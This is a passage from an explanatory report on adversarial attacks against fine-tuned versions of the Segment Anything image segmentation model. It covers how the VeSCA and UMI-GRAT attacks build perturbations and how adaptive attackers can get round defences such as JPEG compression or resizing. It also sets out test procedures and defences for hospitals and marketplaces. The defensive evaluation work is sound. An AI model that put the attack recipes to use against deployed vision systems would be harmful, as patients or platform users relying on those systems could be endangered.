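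The region consists of simplices. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, or vertices, such as a triangle (three) or a tetrahedron (four). In VeSCA, each vertex is a complete altered image, and every other point in the simplex is a weighted average of the vertices:

altered image = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄

The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, so if every vertex is within the perturbation budget, every weighted average of the vertices is too. VeSCA builds four simplices with four vertices each.

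To find the first vertex, it takes ten gradient steps towards this goal:

make ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖ − ‖E(x + δ) − m‖ as large as possible

Here m is the average feature embedding of 40 images from SAM's training set. The first term pushes the image's features away from their clean position, and the second pulls them towards m. Suppose one change moves the features 30 units from their clean position and leaves them 50 units from m, for a total of −20. Another moves them only 28 units but leaves them 40 from m, for a total of −12. The second change has the higher total, so the attack uses it. The second term serves the same purpose as UMI-GRAT's adjustment towards natural photographs.

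VeSCA starts the other three simplices from copies of this first vertex, after cutting each copy into small patches and rotating every patch by a random angle. It then adds vertices to each simplex one by one, keeping the earlier ones fixed. A new vertex begins at the average of the existing ones and moves in ten steps. At each step, VeSCA draws random points from the simplex and moves the new vertex in the direction that increases their average feature distance from the clean image. From the third vertex onwards, it also rewards size:

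make (average feature distance) + λ × log(volume) as large as possible

With three vertices, "volume" means the area of the triangle. Without this term, the vertices could end up almost on top of each other, and the region would be little more than a single image. The weight λ sets how much the volume counts, and Qin and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best.

The last step is to draw random weights, with every combination equally likely, and compute the weighted average of the vertices. Suppose the four vertices change a pixel by +10, +10, −10 and +4, and the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The final change is 4 + 3 − 1 + 0.8 = +6.8. If all four vertices had changed the pixel by +10, the final change would have been +10. The attack therefore weakens only at pixels where the vertices disagree.

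Anyone who wants to use VeSCA may have to write the code. In February 2026 its GitHub page, *SAM_VeSCA* by the user Seveone, contained only a promise to tidy up the code soon. The published steps also omit clipping, although the stated goal requires it. Rotating a patch can change a pixel by much more than the budget of 10, so a developer should clip every vertex back to the budget to keep the comparison with other attacks fair.

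### What VeSCA adds to UMI-GRAT

Qin and colleagues ran both attacks with ε = 10, computing them on SAM's public encoder:

| Target and score | No attack | UMI-GRAT | VeSCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads: recall (%) | 67.9 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Shadows: balance error | 1.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Grounded SAM: average precision | 51.3 | 32.8 | 28.9 |
| Camouflage, CAMO: structure | 0.847 | 0.335 | 0.316 |
| Camouflage, CHAMELEON: structure | 0.896 | 0.322 | 0.317 |

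VeSCA did more damage in every row, but the margins are small. In the paper's abstract, Qin and colleagues put the improvement over earlier methods at 12.7%. This is a relative gain, and it comes from the road test:

(22.964 − 20.045) / 22.964 = 12.7%

The absolute difference is 2.9 percentage points of recall. UMI-GRAT removed 66% of the road model's clean recall, and VeSCA removed 70%. The 12.7% gain is the largest of the seven relative gains that Qin and colleagues list; the smallest is 1.2%, and the average is about 6%.

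The VeSCA paper chose the attack's settings by trying them on the shadow dataset, which probably improved its score there. An attacker who can't query the target can't tune the settings this way, but a developer can and should, because a test should find the worst case.

It is unclear how much the simplices contribute to VeSCA's results. Adding vertices to each simplex raised the shadow error, up to a point. But every version in the main comparison of VeSCA's parts uses simplices, so the comparison doesn't show how well a single altered image would do with the same starting step. UMI-GRAT is the more practical first test because it has public code and does nearly as much damage as VeSCA.

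### Which adapted models inherit the most

The simple attack on public SAM transferred well to ordinary photographs but less well to CT scans and shadows. This may be because CT scans and shadows are further from SAM's training data, and results from VeSCA's starting step support this. VeSCA raised the shadow error to 13.2 with the pull towards the 40 training images, but only to 6.3 without that pull. An attacker can therefore overcome much of the protection this distance gives by using a few dozen public images.

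The kind of fine-tuning may matter more. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the features of three public image encoders other than SAM's, then gave the altered images to versions fine-tuned to classify photographs. The table shows the accuracy left after the attack, in percent:

| Public encoder | Encoder unchanged | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
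|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA gave almost no protection against the attack, while full fine-tuning stopped most of it. This seems to contradict the road result, if the road model was fully fine-tuned.

One possible reason is the strength of the attack. Pulfer and colleagues limited the overall change to the image, equivalent to about 2.5 levels per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. Attacks with ε = 10 can change every value by up to four times as much. The amount of training may also differ, since Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, while the road dataset has 180 satellite images. More training could have moved the weights further from the public ones.

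Knowing that a model was fully fine-tuned is not enough to judge how exposed it is. A developer can measure the inherited weakness directly, as Xia and colleagues did, by comparing how far an attack moves the public encoder's features with how far it moves the adapted encoder's. If the two distances are nearly equal, the adapted encoder has inherited the weakness, however the developer trained it.

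### Start with clean images and random noise

The test starts with the model's score without an attack, on images that the developer didn't use for training. This score has to come from the same set-up as the rest of the test. Xia and colleagues measured the shadow model's error without an attack as 1.43, while Qin and colleagues measured it as 1.01, so an attacked score from one laboratory can't fairly be compared with a clean score from another.

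If the model takes prompts, they must also stay the same throughout. *BREPS* (2026), a study of box prompts, searched for the boxes that gave the best and worst masks. On a dataset of heart scans, the smallest SAM had an IoU of 52.3 out of 100 with the best boxes and 14.8 with the worst.

The next step is to add random noise of the same size as the attack, which shows how much damage comes from disturbing the image at all. Gradient-sign attacks push many pixel values to +ε or −ε, so the fairest comparison randomly adds or subtracts exactly ε for each value. If ε = 10, noise spread evenly between −10 and +10 has a root-mean-square size of only 10/√3, or about 5.8, so using it would overstate how much of the damage is specific to the attack.

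If the score falls a lot with random noise alone, the model has a problem with image quality whether or not anyone attacks it.

### Attack it from the public model

The developer then simulates an attack by an outsider who has only the public weights. They compute the attack on the exact SAM checkpoint that the adapted model came from and run the altered images through the adapted model. Repeating the test with the other public sizes of SAM shows what happens if the attacker guesses the wrong size.

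This part should include at least a simple gradient-sign attack on the encoder and UMI-GRAT. Adding several more attacks of the same type gains little, and one that works differently is more useful. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024), attacks that change pixels directly did not transfer from other medical models to SAM-Med3D, a version of SAM for three-dimensional scans. An attack that changes the image's frequencies, mainly its broad, gradual variations in brightness, transferred better. A developer who had tried only the first type might have concluded that SAM-Med3D was safe from transfer attacks.

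### Attack it with its own weights

A white-box attack on the adapted model estimates the most damage possible within the budget. This estimate is a reference point for the transfer results, because an outsider with only the public weights should not be able to do more damage.

The standard loss for such attacks, cross-entropy, works poorly on masks. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, explain why. The attack has to change the answer for 100,000 pixels or more. In a mask with two options, object and background, each pixel's influence on the next step depends on

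1 − p

where p is the probability the model gives to the correct option. A pixel that is still right, with p = 0.9, has an influence of 0.1. A pixel that is already wrong, with p = 0.01, has an influence of 0.99. The attack therefore spends most of its effort on pixels it has already changed.

Croce and colleagues combined three losses that avoid this in an attack called SEA (segmentation ensemble attack):

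- The first ignores any pixel that is already wrong.
- The second does the same but gives more weight to pixels from rare classes, so that a small organ isn't lost among the background pixels.
- The third uses a different measure of error, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in which a pixel's influence fades to zero as it becomes more wrong.

Each attack runs for 300 steps. The first 90 use twice the intended budget, the next 90 use one and a half times the budget, and the last 120 use the budget itself. Starting with a larger change than the budget allows and then shrinking it keeps the attack from getting stuck.

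SEA takes the worst result across the three losses, and the effect can be large. In tests at ε = 12 on a model that Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attacks, an earlier attack designed for segmentation left mIoU at 26.4 out of 100, while SEA lowered it to 5.5.

SEA suits adapted models with fixed classes, such as a set of organs. For a model that takes prompts, a developer can treat object and background as the two classes. Attacking the adapted encoder's features directly is also worthwhile. Pulfer and colleagues compared mask and feature attacks on DINOv2 models with a segmentation layer. The mask attack did slightly more damage to the smaller model, and the feature attack did slightly more to the larger one.

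### Check that the attack works

A high score under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the attack was too weak. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on segmentation models trained to resist attacks, and kept the most successful attack for each image. On street scenes, the weakest attack lowered one model's mIoU only from 49.63 to 45.29, which would suggest that the model is robust, but using the most successful attack for each image lowered it to 0.02.

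A few checks can reveal a broken attack:

- Many small steps should do more damage than one large step.
- The white-box attack should do more damage than the transfer attacks, and both should do more than random noise.
- The damage should grow with the budget, and a very large budget should destroy the mask completely.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a defence called Sabre that failed the first check. Its developers reported higher accuracy after 100 attack steps than after one. Fixing one line of code was enough to break the defence.

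Attacks that use gradients can also fail because the gradient is useless. For example, if a product rounds pixel values before the model reads them, the gradient through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere, even though harmful changes to the image still exist. SEA can make such a model look more robust than it is, because all three of its attacks need gradients. Adding a query attack, which needs no gradients, helps to catch this.

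If the product cleans or filters images before the model processes them, the test attack has to account for that step. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes new attacks on thirteen published defences, each designed for the defence it targets, and argues that no claim of robustness is convincing without a strong test of this kind.

Many of these checks appear in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist by Carlini and others that researchers still use as a standard in 2026. According to its introduction, a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item, so developers still have to think about how their particular model might fail.

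### Budgets, repeat runs and the real file

Testing at a single perturbation budget (ε) can be misleading. At ε = 10 almost any unprotected model may fail, so a test there is little help in comparing two versions of it. Testing at ε = 2, 4 and 8 shows how quickly the score falls and whether an attacker would need changes large enough for someone to notice.

Attacks involve random numbers, so each one needs several runs. How to combine the results depends on the attacker. Someone with one try and no feedback can expect the average result, while a seller who can keep uploading photographs until one works will get something closer to the best result for each image.

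The choice of images adds uncertainty too. If scores vary between patients with a standard deviation s, the average over n patients has a standard error of about s/√n. With s = 15 points, that is 4.3 points for 12 patients and 1.9 for 60. Because slices from the same patient resemble each other, n is the number of patients, not slices.

The last variation is to test images along the path they take in the product, from stored file to model. An attacker usually has to alter a file, which the product may then shrink, compress or convert. Pulfer and colleagues saved their altered images as 8-bit files and reloaded them before testing, which rounds every pixel value to a whole number. They also say that resizing or flipping an image weakens their attack.

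Medical scans need another conversion. A CT scan has far more than 256 brightness levels, and software usually picks a range and maps it to the 0 to 255 scale. If that range is 400 units wide, one level is about 1.6 units, and ε = 10 corresponds to about 16 units in the original scan. Changes to tissue outside the range may disappear.

An attacker who knows about these steps can include them when computing the attack, for example by calculating the gradient through the resizing. A developer should test attacks computed with and without these steps. If only the attack computed without them fails, the product's security depends on the attacker not knowing how it prepares images.

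### A worked example

Suppose a hospital tests a tool that outlines tumours on scans from 60 patients, 20 of whom have small tumours. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** The first three columns give the mean Dice score out of 100.

| Scans | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Small tumours missed at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86 | 86 | 86 | 1 of 20 |
| Random noise | 86 | 85 | 83 | 2 of 20 |
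| Simple attack from public SAM | 83 | 76 | 61 | 9 of 20 |
| UMI-GRAT from public SAM | 79 | 62 | 34 | 16 of 20 |
| UMI-GRAT, added to the stored file | 84 | 77 | 58 | 10 of 20 |
| UMI-GRAT, stored file, allowing for resizing | 80 | 66 | 41 | 14 of 20 |
| White-box attack on the adapted model | 41 | 12 | 3 | 20 of 20 |

Random noise at ε = 8 causes a drop of only 3 points, so nearly all the damage in the rows below it comes from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

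The next thing to work out is how much of the possible damage an attacker can do without the adapted weights:

share = (noise score − transfer score) / (noise score − white-box score)

For UMI-GRAT at ε = 2, this is (86 − 79) / (86 − 41), or 16%. At ε = 8, it is (83 − 34) / (83 − 3), or 61%. Keeping the weights private therefore protects this tool well against very small changes but much less against larger ones.

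The two stored-file rows describe a more realistic attacker. At ε = 8, resizing raises the score from 34 to 58. But the score drops to 41 if the attacker accounts for the resizing, so the hospital should plan for a score of 41.

The last column matters most to patients. Under the simple attack, the tool misses almost half of the small tumours, although its average Dice score is still 61, which might suggest a mediocre but usable model.

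If the white-box score at ε = 8 had been 50 instead of 3, it would have been higher than the transfer score of 34. That would mean the white-box attack was broken, not that the model was robust, and the hospital would have to fix the attack before drawing any conclusions.

### Averages and scales that mislead

As usually computed, mIoU can stay high even when a model misses small objects. Many researchers add up the pixels of each class over all the images and then calculate one IoU per class. Suppose a bird fills 10,000 pixels in one photograph and 100 in another. If the model outlines the large bird perfectly and misses the small one, the pooled IoU is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99. Averaging the IoUs of the two photographs gives (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5.

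Halmosi and colleagues found this effect in one of the models that Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. Under the ten attacks, its mIoU was 32.79 when they pooled the pixels and 13.20 when they averaged over images. In their examples, the attacks deleted small birds completely but left much of a large one. A developer should therefore decide before the test which objects the model must not miss, then report both averages and list the worst cases separately.

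Error scores can also mislead, because a large relative increase can look like a collapse when it isn't one. VeSCA raised the shadow model's balance error from 1.0 to 13.2. That is thirteen times the clean error, but only a quarter of the way from the clean score to the 50 that an empty mask would get.

Recall has the opposite problem, because a model that marks the whole image as road finds every road and scores 100%. To avoid misreading an unfamiliar score, a developer can calculate it for an empty mask and a full one before the test.

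### Tests of medical and satellite versions

Recent tests of medical SAMs mostly cover ordinary image faults rather than attacks. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) tested MedSAM and SAM-Med2D with five fine-tuning methods and 19 kinds of fault, such as noise and motion blur. Full fine-tuning did best. Its IoU fell by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.029 for training only the encoder or only the decoder. The direction matches Pulfer and colleagues' results, but the differences are tiny.

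Nine of the fifteen most harmful faults were specific to medical images, so a general-purpose set of distortions would have missed them. A hospital should also test with the faults its own scanners produce.

*When Adaptation Hurts* (2026) looks at the risk that fine-tuning improves a model's results on familiar scans but worsens them on scans from elsewhere or when the model is given badly drawn boxes. It compares several ways of adapting MedSAM, including full fine-tuning and LoRA, using inaccurate boxes in both training and testing. A developer can run a similar check by repeating the clean test on scans from a second hospital.

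In *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Vision-Language Models in Medical Image Segmentation*, Budathoki and Dhakal (2025) used adapters to fine-tune models that take text prompts, then attacked them with full access to the weights. Dice and IoU scores dropped significantly. They also searched for a universal perturbation but didn't find one. Universal attacks on SAM have worked well on everyday images, so this failure may be due to their search method as much as to the models. For adapted medical SAMs, the clearest evidence on attacks built from the public weights is still Xia and colleagues' test on abdominal scans from 12 patients.

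The main test of a deliberate attack on satellite images used the road model. Its dataset covers 20 US cities. Qin and colleagues report only recall, so the results show how many real roads the model misses under attack but not how many false ones it draws. Someone who maps rural tracks or flood damage with an adapted SAM would have to run the test on their own images and measure both kinds of error.

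## Reducing the exposure: robust training, input cleaning and system design

If tests show that an attacker with the public SAM weights can break an adapted model, the developer can retrain the model, clean its input images, or change the system around it. Researchers have mostly studied the first two, often on image classifiers, and these defences tend to reduce accuracy on normal images. System changes have been studied less, but for some products they are cheaper and more reliable.

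### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the worst version of each training image within the perturbation budget, instead of on the image itself:

choose the weights θ to minimize the average over images of [ the largest L( f(x + δ), y ) for any δ within ε ]

This is called a min-max problem because the attack inside the brackets maximizes the error and the training outside them minimizes it. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the images with a few gradient-sign steps, then updates the weights using the altered images. It has to compute new attacks for each batch because every update changes which alterations increase the error most.

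Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten attack steps per update takes about eleven times as much. For Feyn's MultiMatte, 14,000 training steps would become the equivalent of 154,000 ordinary ones.

Adversarial training usually costs accuracy too. The model learns to give the same answer for every image within ε of the original, so it has to ignore faint details that an attacker could fake or erase, even when those details are real. A version called TRADES makes the compromise explicit by minimizing

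L( f(x), y ) + β × [ difference between f(x) and f(x + δ) ]

The first term rewards accuracy on clean images and the second rewards stability under attack. A larger β gives more weight to stability.

### ASAM improves accuracy, not security

A developer looking for an adversarially trained SAM may well find *ASAM* first. Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) made it by tuning the smallest SAM on altered copies of 1% of the images in SA-1B. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn each photograph into a compact code, changed the code slightly in the direction that increased SAM's error, and used the generator again to turn the result back into a realistic photograph. A second network kept the objects' shapes the same so that the original masks still fitted.

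With box prompts, ASAM's mIoU averaged 1.3 points higher than SAM's across 14 datasets. Tuning SAM on ordinary gradient-sign examples lowered its average mIoU from 76.7 to 53.9 on seven of the datasets and from 75.8 to 56.2 on the other seven.

All of these scores are for unattacked images. Li and colleagues present ASAM as a way to make SAM more accurate, and they report no test against deliberate attacks. ASAM's design also makes protection unlikely, because they trained only a few vectors in the mask decoder, about 0.001% of the model, and left the image encoder as Meta released it. An image that ruins public SAM's feature embedding therefore ruins ASAM's in the same way.

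### Robust SAM changes 512 numbers in the encoder

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, set out to resist attacks. They worked on the convolutional layers at the end of SAM's encoder, which hold about 600,000 numbers, and split each layer's weight matrix into three:

W = U P Vᵀ

U and V define a set of directions in the features, and the diagonal matrix P sets the strength of each one. Long and colleagues trained only P, which has 512 numbers in total. Training can therefore strengthen or weaken the existing directions but can't create new ones.

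They trained on attacked photographs from a dataset called VOC and compared the result with other ways of adapting SAM, all with ε = 16. Their strongest attack suppresses the encoder features that matter most to both clicks and boxes. The table gives the mIoU on SA-1B:

| What they trained | Clean, boxes | Clean, clicks | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original SAM) | 94.0 | 32.0 | 8.1 |
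| Nearly all weights | 8.6 | 3.9 | 11.8 |
| Adapters | 49.4 | 13.1 | 16.9 |
| LoRA | 58.0 | 15.6 | 31.9 |
| 512 numbers (Robust SAM) | 74.0 | 28.7 | 36.0 |

Robust SAM did best under attack and lost the least accuracy on clean images, though that loss was still 20 points with box prompts. Long and colleagues conclude that which weights are trained matters more than how many. The training data may also matter, because every version was trained only on attacked images, and the versions whose weights could change more may have lost more accuracy on clean ones.

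Long and colleagues also seem to have prepared their attacked images in advance, using the original SAM, rather than attacking the model again as it learned. If so, the score of 36.0 measures how well Robust SAM handles attacks aimed at public SAM, and an attack aimed at Robust SAM itself could do more damage. The result for these transferred attacks is more relevant to a private adapted model, but an attacker who guessed the defence could tune the same 512 numbers on the same public dataset and use the result as a surrogate.

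### Secure fine-tuning of a public encoder

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) developed Gen-AF, a method for people who adapt a public encoder with limited computing power (*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*). They tested it on image classifiers.

Gen-AF first trains the whole model on attacked images while trying to preserve what the encoder has already learned. It sets the encoder's learning rate to one-fiftieth of the classifier's. In one test, raising the encoder's rate a hundredfold cut accuracy on clean images from 77.84% to 24.51%. Gen-AF also penalizes changes in how images' features relate to each other, so that two images with similar features when clean should still have similar features when attacked.

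A second stage recovers some accuracy. Gen-AF disturbs the layers one at a time to find which matter least to robustness, then retrains the least important 20% on clean images.

With an encoder trained on ImageNet and adapted to STL10, a small photograph dataset, Gen-AF reached 68.69% accuracy on clean images and 62.28% under the universal attack that the same group had published in 2023. TRADES reached 50.79% on clean images and 50.66% under the attack, while ordinary training reached 62.81% on clean images. Gen-AF was also about three times as fast as TRADES, taking 20.9 seconds per pass through the data instead of 60.9.

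On a dataset of animal photographs, Gen-AF raised accuracy on clean images from 59.96% to 90.79% for the same encoder. It is odd for adversarial training to improve clean accuracy, which suggests that the ordinary models were a weak baseline. On photographs of house numbers, Gen-AF lowered clean accuracy from 69.55% to 64.24%.

The encoders were small networks that read 64 × 64 pixel images, and the attacks were universal patterns computed on public encoders. Zhou and colleagues don't report attacks computed on the hardened models. Someone adapting SAM could use the same recipe with a loss for masks, but these results don't show how well the resulting model would resist an attack like UMI-GRAT, which alters each image separately.

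### Whether a robust base model stays robust

A developer could avoid much of this work by starting from an encoder that already resists attacks. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes Robust CLIP, a version of an image and text encoder whose makers trained it on attacked images without labels, so that models built on it would inherit its robustness. For SAM, one way to pursue the same aim would be to train a new encoder R to match the original encoder E:

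choose R to minimize the average of [ the largest ‖R(x + δ) − E(x)‖ for any δ within ε ]

The new encoder would learn to produce the same features for an attacked image as SAM's original encoder produces for the clean version. Because it learns to match SAM's own embeddings, existing decoders might work with it after little or no retraining.

Robustness seems to carry over if the developer doesn't change the encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that differences in robustness between pre-trained classifiers largely persist when a developer trains only a new final layer. The effect of training that changes the encoder is less clear. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests 231 models adapted with seven methods, starting from the hypothesis that models lose robust general features as they learn the details of a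 new task. It measures robustness repeatedly during fine-tuning. A developer can do the same and keep the checkpoint with the best balance of robustness and accuracy.

An adversarially trained base could still help against transfer attacks even if fine-tuning weakens its resistance to white-box ones. An attack changes the adapted encoder's features partly through the public base and partly through whatever fine-tuning added. Adversarial training of the base makes the first part of that change small. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit the second part, so an attacker with the adapted weights might still do a lot of damage, but an attacker with only the public weights can't target it. Neither of these two papers tests on SAM whether a robust base gives this protection.

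### Changing, hiding or combining encoders

Full fine-tuning protected Pulfer and colleagues' classifiers much better than LoRA did, but it doesn't seem to have protected the SAM road model. It is worth trying if the developer has enough data and tests the result.

Retraining only the final part of the model, even on attacked images, is a poor defence. When Zhou and colleagues applied adversarial training to the last layer of their classifiers, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the attacker had an exact copy of the encoder.

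Two common ways of making a model smaller didn't help much either. Pruning, which removes the least important weights, reduced the attacks' success only slightly, and only after it had removed at least 60% of the weights and lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the old one, and the attacks still succeeded against the distilled models more than half the time on average.

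Replacing SAM with another public base model helps only while the attacker doesn't know which one it is. An unpublished base should help more. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes attacks on 352 classifiers made from 21 families of public models. Having the public model's weights helped the attacker as much as knowing everything else about the target, such as its training data and fine-tuning method. This suggests that withholding the base denies the attacker a great deal of useful information, although the study doesn't cover segmentation. Most people who adapt SAM, however, couldn't afford to train an unpublished encoder of similar quality.

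Combining several public encoders probably adds little protection, because an attacker can compute a single change against all of them. Suppose a model uses two encoders whose gradients are equally large and unrelated. If the attacker follows the sign of the summed gradients, the change has, to a first approximation, about 1/√2, or 71%, of its full effect on each encoder. With three encoders, it has 58%. Adding a second encoder is therefore roughly like reducing the attacker's budget from ε = 10 to 7, and the first SAM's masks already fail badly at much smaller budgets. Real encoders often share weaknesses, which would make the attack easier still.

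Adding a private encoder may protect adapted models better. In *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) present ZePAD, which combines two public encoders, trained further on attacked images, with one trained locally on clean images. The local part tends to be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones. ZePAD uses this difference to choose an answer and to detect attacks.

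The method sometimes sacrifices accuracy, despite the title. With public encoders trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, average accuracy on clean images was nearly unchanged on two datasets and higher on four others. But one encoder's accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 96.22% to 92.39%. The largest average gain, from 66.41% to 94.59% on house numbers, probably comes from adding an encoder trained on the task's own images.

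Lei and colleagues also seem to misread the effect of Gen-AF, which they say lowered accuracy on clean images from 81.99% to 68.69%. In the Gen-AF results, the first number belongs to an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and the second to one trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose for both, from 81.99% to 82.14% for the CIFAR10 encoder and from 62.81% to 68.69% for the ImageNet encoder.

Using three encoders with SAM would nearly triple the computation per image, since the encoder accounts for almost all of it. The private encoder would also have to be much smaller than SAM's, or few developers could afford to train it.

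### Cleaning the image first

Many products already compress or resize images before the model processes them, which can accidentally remove part of an attack. JPEG compression describes each small block of an image by a set of coefficients, from broad gradients to fine texture, and rounds each coefficient to the nearest multiple of some step. If a coefficient is 31 and the step is 10, JPEG stores 30. An attack that raises the coefficient by 3, to 34, has no effect on the stored value, which is still 30. An attack that raises it by 5, to 36, makes JPEG store 40, so the stored value changes by 10.

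Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. When an image is halved, changes of +10, −10, +10 and −10 in a block of four pixels can average to zero, whereas four changes of +10 still average +10. Resizing therefore weakens fine, irregular patterns more than smooth ones.

Zhou and colleagues tried nineteen ways of degrading images before a traffic-sign classifier processed them, including JPEG compression, blur, pixelation and added noise. Even at the highest strength, none brought the success rate of their 2023 attack below 40%. The mildest levels of artificial fog and snow reduced accuracy on clean images by more than half on average, though fog is not a practical defence.

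Input processing may work better against visible patches when combined with a hardened model. Gen-AF with degraded images classified more than 90% of patched traffic signs correctly, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Perhaps blurring weakens the patch, while training on attacked images makes the model less sensitive to the blur.

The defence experiments on SAM 2 and SAM 3 are less informative than they look. In their UAP-SAM2 paper, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of processing: "spatter", which covers parts of the image with artificial splashes, and "saturate", which changes colour strength. Both lowered SAM 2's scores on clean video and barely changed those under attack. The AdvPCS paper repeats the test on SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. As the processing became stronger, the mIoU on clean images fell from about 70 to 40, while Zhou and colleagues found that the attacked score always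 stayed below 15.

Both papers also tested pruning. Removing 40% of SAM 2's weights substantially harmed clean results without restoring the attacked ones. For SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, removing 60% lowered the clean mIoU from about 70 to below 5, and the attacked score stayed near zero.

These experiments rule out spatter, saturation and pruning as defences against the two attacks. Neither paper tests compression, resizing or denoising, which a developer would be more likely to use.

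A trained input cleaner can be more selective. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (Liu and Huang, 2025) puts an auto-encoder, which compresses an image and rebuilds it, in front of an almost unchanged base model. Liu and Huang designed the auto-encoder to keep the base model's features stable under attack, and report that later tasks became more robust. This approach suits a developer who can't retrain SAM's encoder.

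Diffusion-based purification goes further and partly regenerates the image. It first mixes the image with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

A generator then removes the noise step by step. Such generators usually rescale pixel values to the range −1 to 1. With a = 0.9, the noise then has a typical size of about 40 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, while an attack of ε = 10 shrinks to 9.5. The noise can therefore hide the attack, and the generator restores the content that is likely given its training images.

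But the noise also hides small, faint objects. This matters more on a medical scan than on a street photograph, because the generator might replace a small tumour with healthy tissue, particularly if it has seen few tumours. Zhou and colleagues considered purification but did not test it, because training a generator takes too much computing for the developers they had in mind. A hospital would need to check whether purification causes missed tumours on clean scans before testing it against attacks.

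### When the attacker knows about the defence

An attack may fail against a cleaned image only because the attacker left out the cleaning step. If g is that step and f is the model, an attacker who knows about g can instead look for

the δ within ε that makes L( f( g(x + δ) ), y ) as large as possible

In the JPEG example, this attacker would raise the coefficient by 5 instead of 3. Against resizing, the attacker would choose smoother patterns, which survive the averaging. Rounding gives no useful gradient, but g(x) is close to x, so the attacker can run the real cleaning step and then calculate the gradient as if that step had changed nothing. If the cleaning involves random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

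A developer can keep the cleaning step secret, but common settings are easy to guess, employees may know them, and an attacker who can submit images can try several. Secrecy also makes the protection hard to assess, because it could disappear without anyone noticing.

For this reason, a successful attack is stronger evidence of vulnerability than a failed one is of robustness. UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS succeeded without accounting for spatter or saturation, so an attacker who did account for them should do at least as well. Robust SAM and Gen-AF resisted attacks computed on other models, but a better-informed attacker might still defeat them.

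### Controlling the images and checking the masks

The attacks work only if the altered image reaches the model. The following measures are mostly ordinary security practice, and the studies above don't test how much they would protect an adapted SAM.

Limiting who can edit stored images, and recording every change, makes attacks harder to deliver. A digital signature can reveal whether an image was changed on its way to the model. The camera or scanner computes a short code from the whole file and signs it with a secret key. The segmentation tool recomputes the code and checks the signature, which no longer matches if even one pixel has changed. Resizing or compression therefore has to happen after the check. A signature doesn't help if someone steals the key, tampers with the device before it signs, or places a patch in front of the camera.

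Checks on the model's output can catch some of the attacks that get through. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes defences that compare a model's predictions on different versions of the same image. For SAM, a developer could segment an image and a slightly resized copy, then flag the image if the masks don't match. An attacker who knows about the check can compute a change that works on both versions.

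Prompting the same model several times may not help much, because the outputs share the same damaged features. When Wang and colleagues attacked SAM 3, they found only limited recovery from combining several prompts, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or filtering the results across video frames. The attack weakened most when they removed the part that disturbs the image features.

An unrelated model is a better cross-check because the attacker has to fool it too. It should have a different encoder, since many SAM variants with other names still contain Meta's. If the model is private, the attacker can't use its gradient to compute the attack.

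The system can also send implausible masks to a person for review. A liver in ten pieces, or an organ that disappears for one slice and then returns, probably indicates an error. These checks should catch the badly broken masks that UMI-GRAT causes on CT scans. They would miss a more careful attack that removes only a tumour from the mask, because a mask with no tumour is plausible.

### What the hospital and the marketplace should do

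The hospital should begin by securing the path from the scanner to the tool. Signing scans, restricting who can edit them and logging changes would stop most outsiders. These measures also help against someone who swaps patients' files, which adversarial training can't prevent. Scans that arrive on a disc from another clinic need a separate safeguard, such as having a doctor outline the tumour before seeing the model's mask.

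A second model would add little work for doctors here. If the hospital processes 100 scans a day and the two models disagree on 1% of normal scans, a doctor would have one extra scan to check each day. Adversarial training is a lower priority because it could make outlines worse for every patient to stop an attack that needs inside access. It would be more worth considering if many scans came from outside the hospital and tests showed little loss of accuracy on small tumours.

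The marketplace can't control its sellers' photographs, and requiring signatures would exclude many cameras, so it should assume that some images are hostile. Full fine-tuning and adversarial training are worth testing, since a somewhat rougher outline of an ordinary product does little harm. The site should also run an unrelated classifier on the whole photograph, so that making SAM miss the rifle isn't enough to get it listed. Limiting repeated, nearly identical uploads would make it harder for an attacker to keep trying.

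False alarms matter more at this scale. Suppose sellers upload a million photographs a day, 100 of them altered, and the checks flag 90% of the altered ones and 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 photographs a day, only 90 of them altered. A change of ε = 10 doesn't hide a rifle from a person, so reviewers could judge each one quickly. At five seconds per photograph, the reviews would take about 14 hours a day, which is two people's work. The site would still miss ten altered photographs a day.

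### Who should pay for robustness

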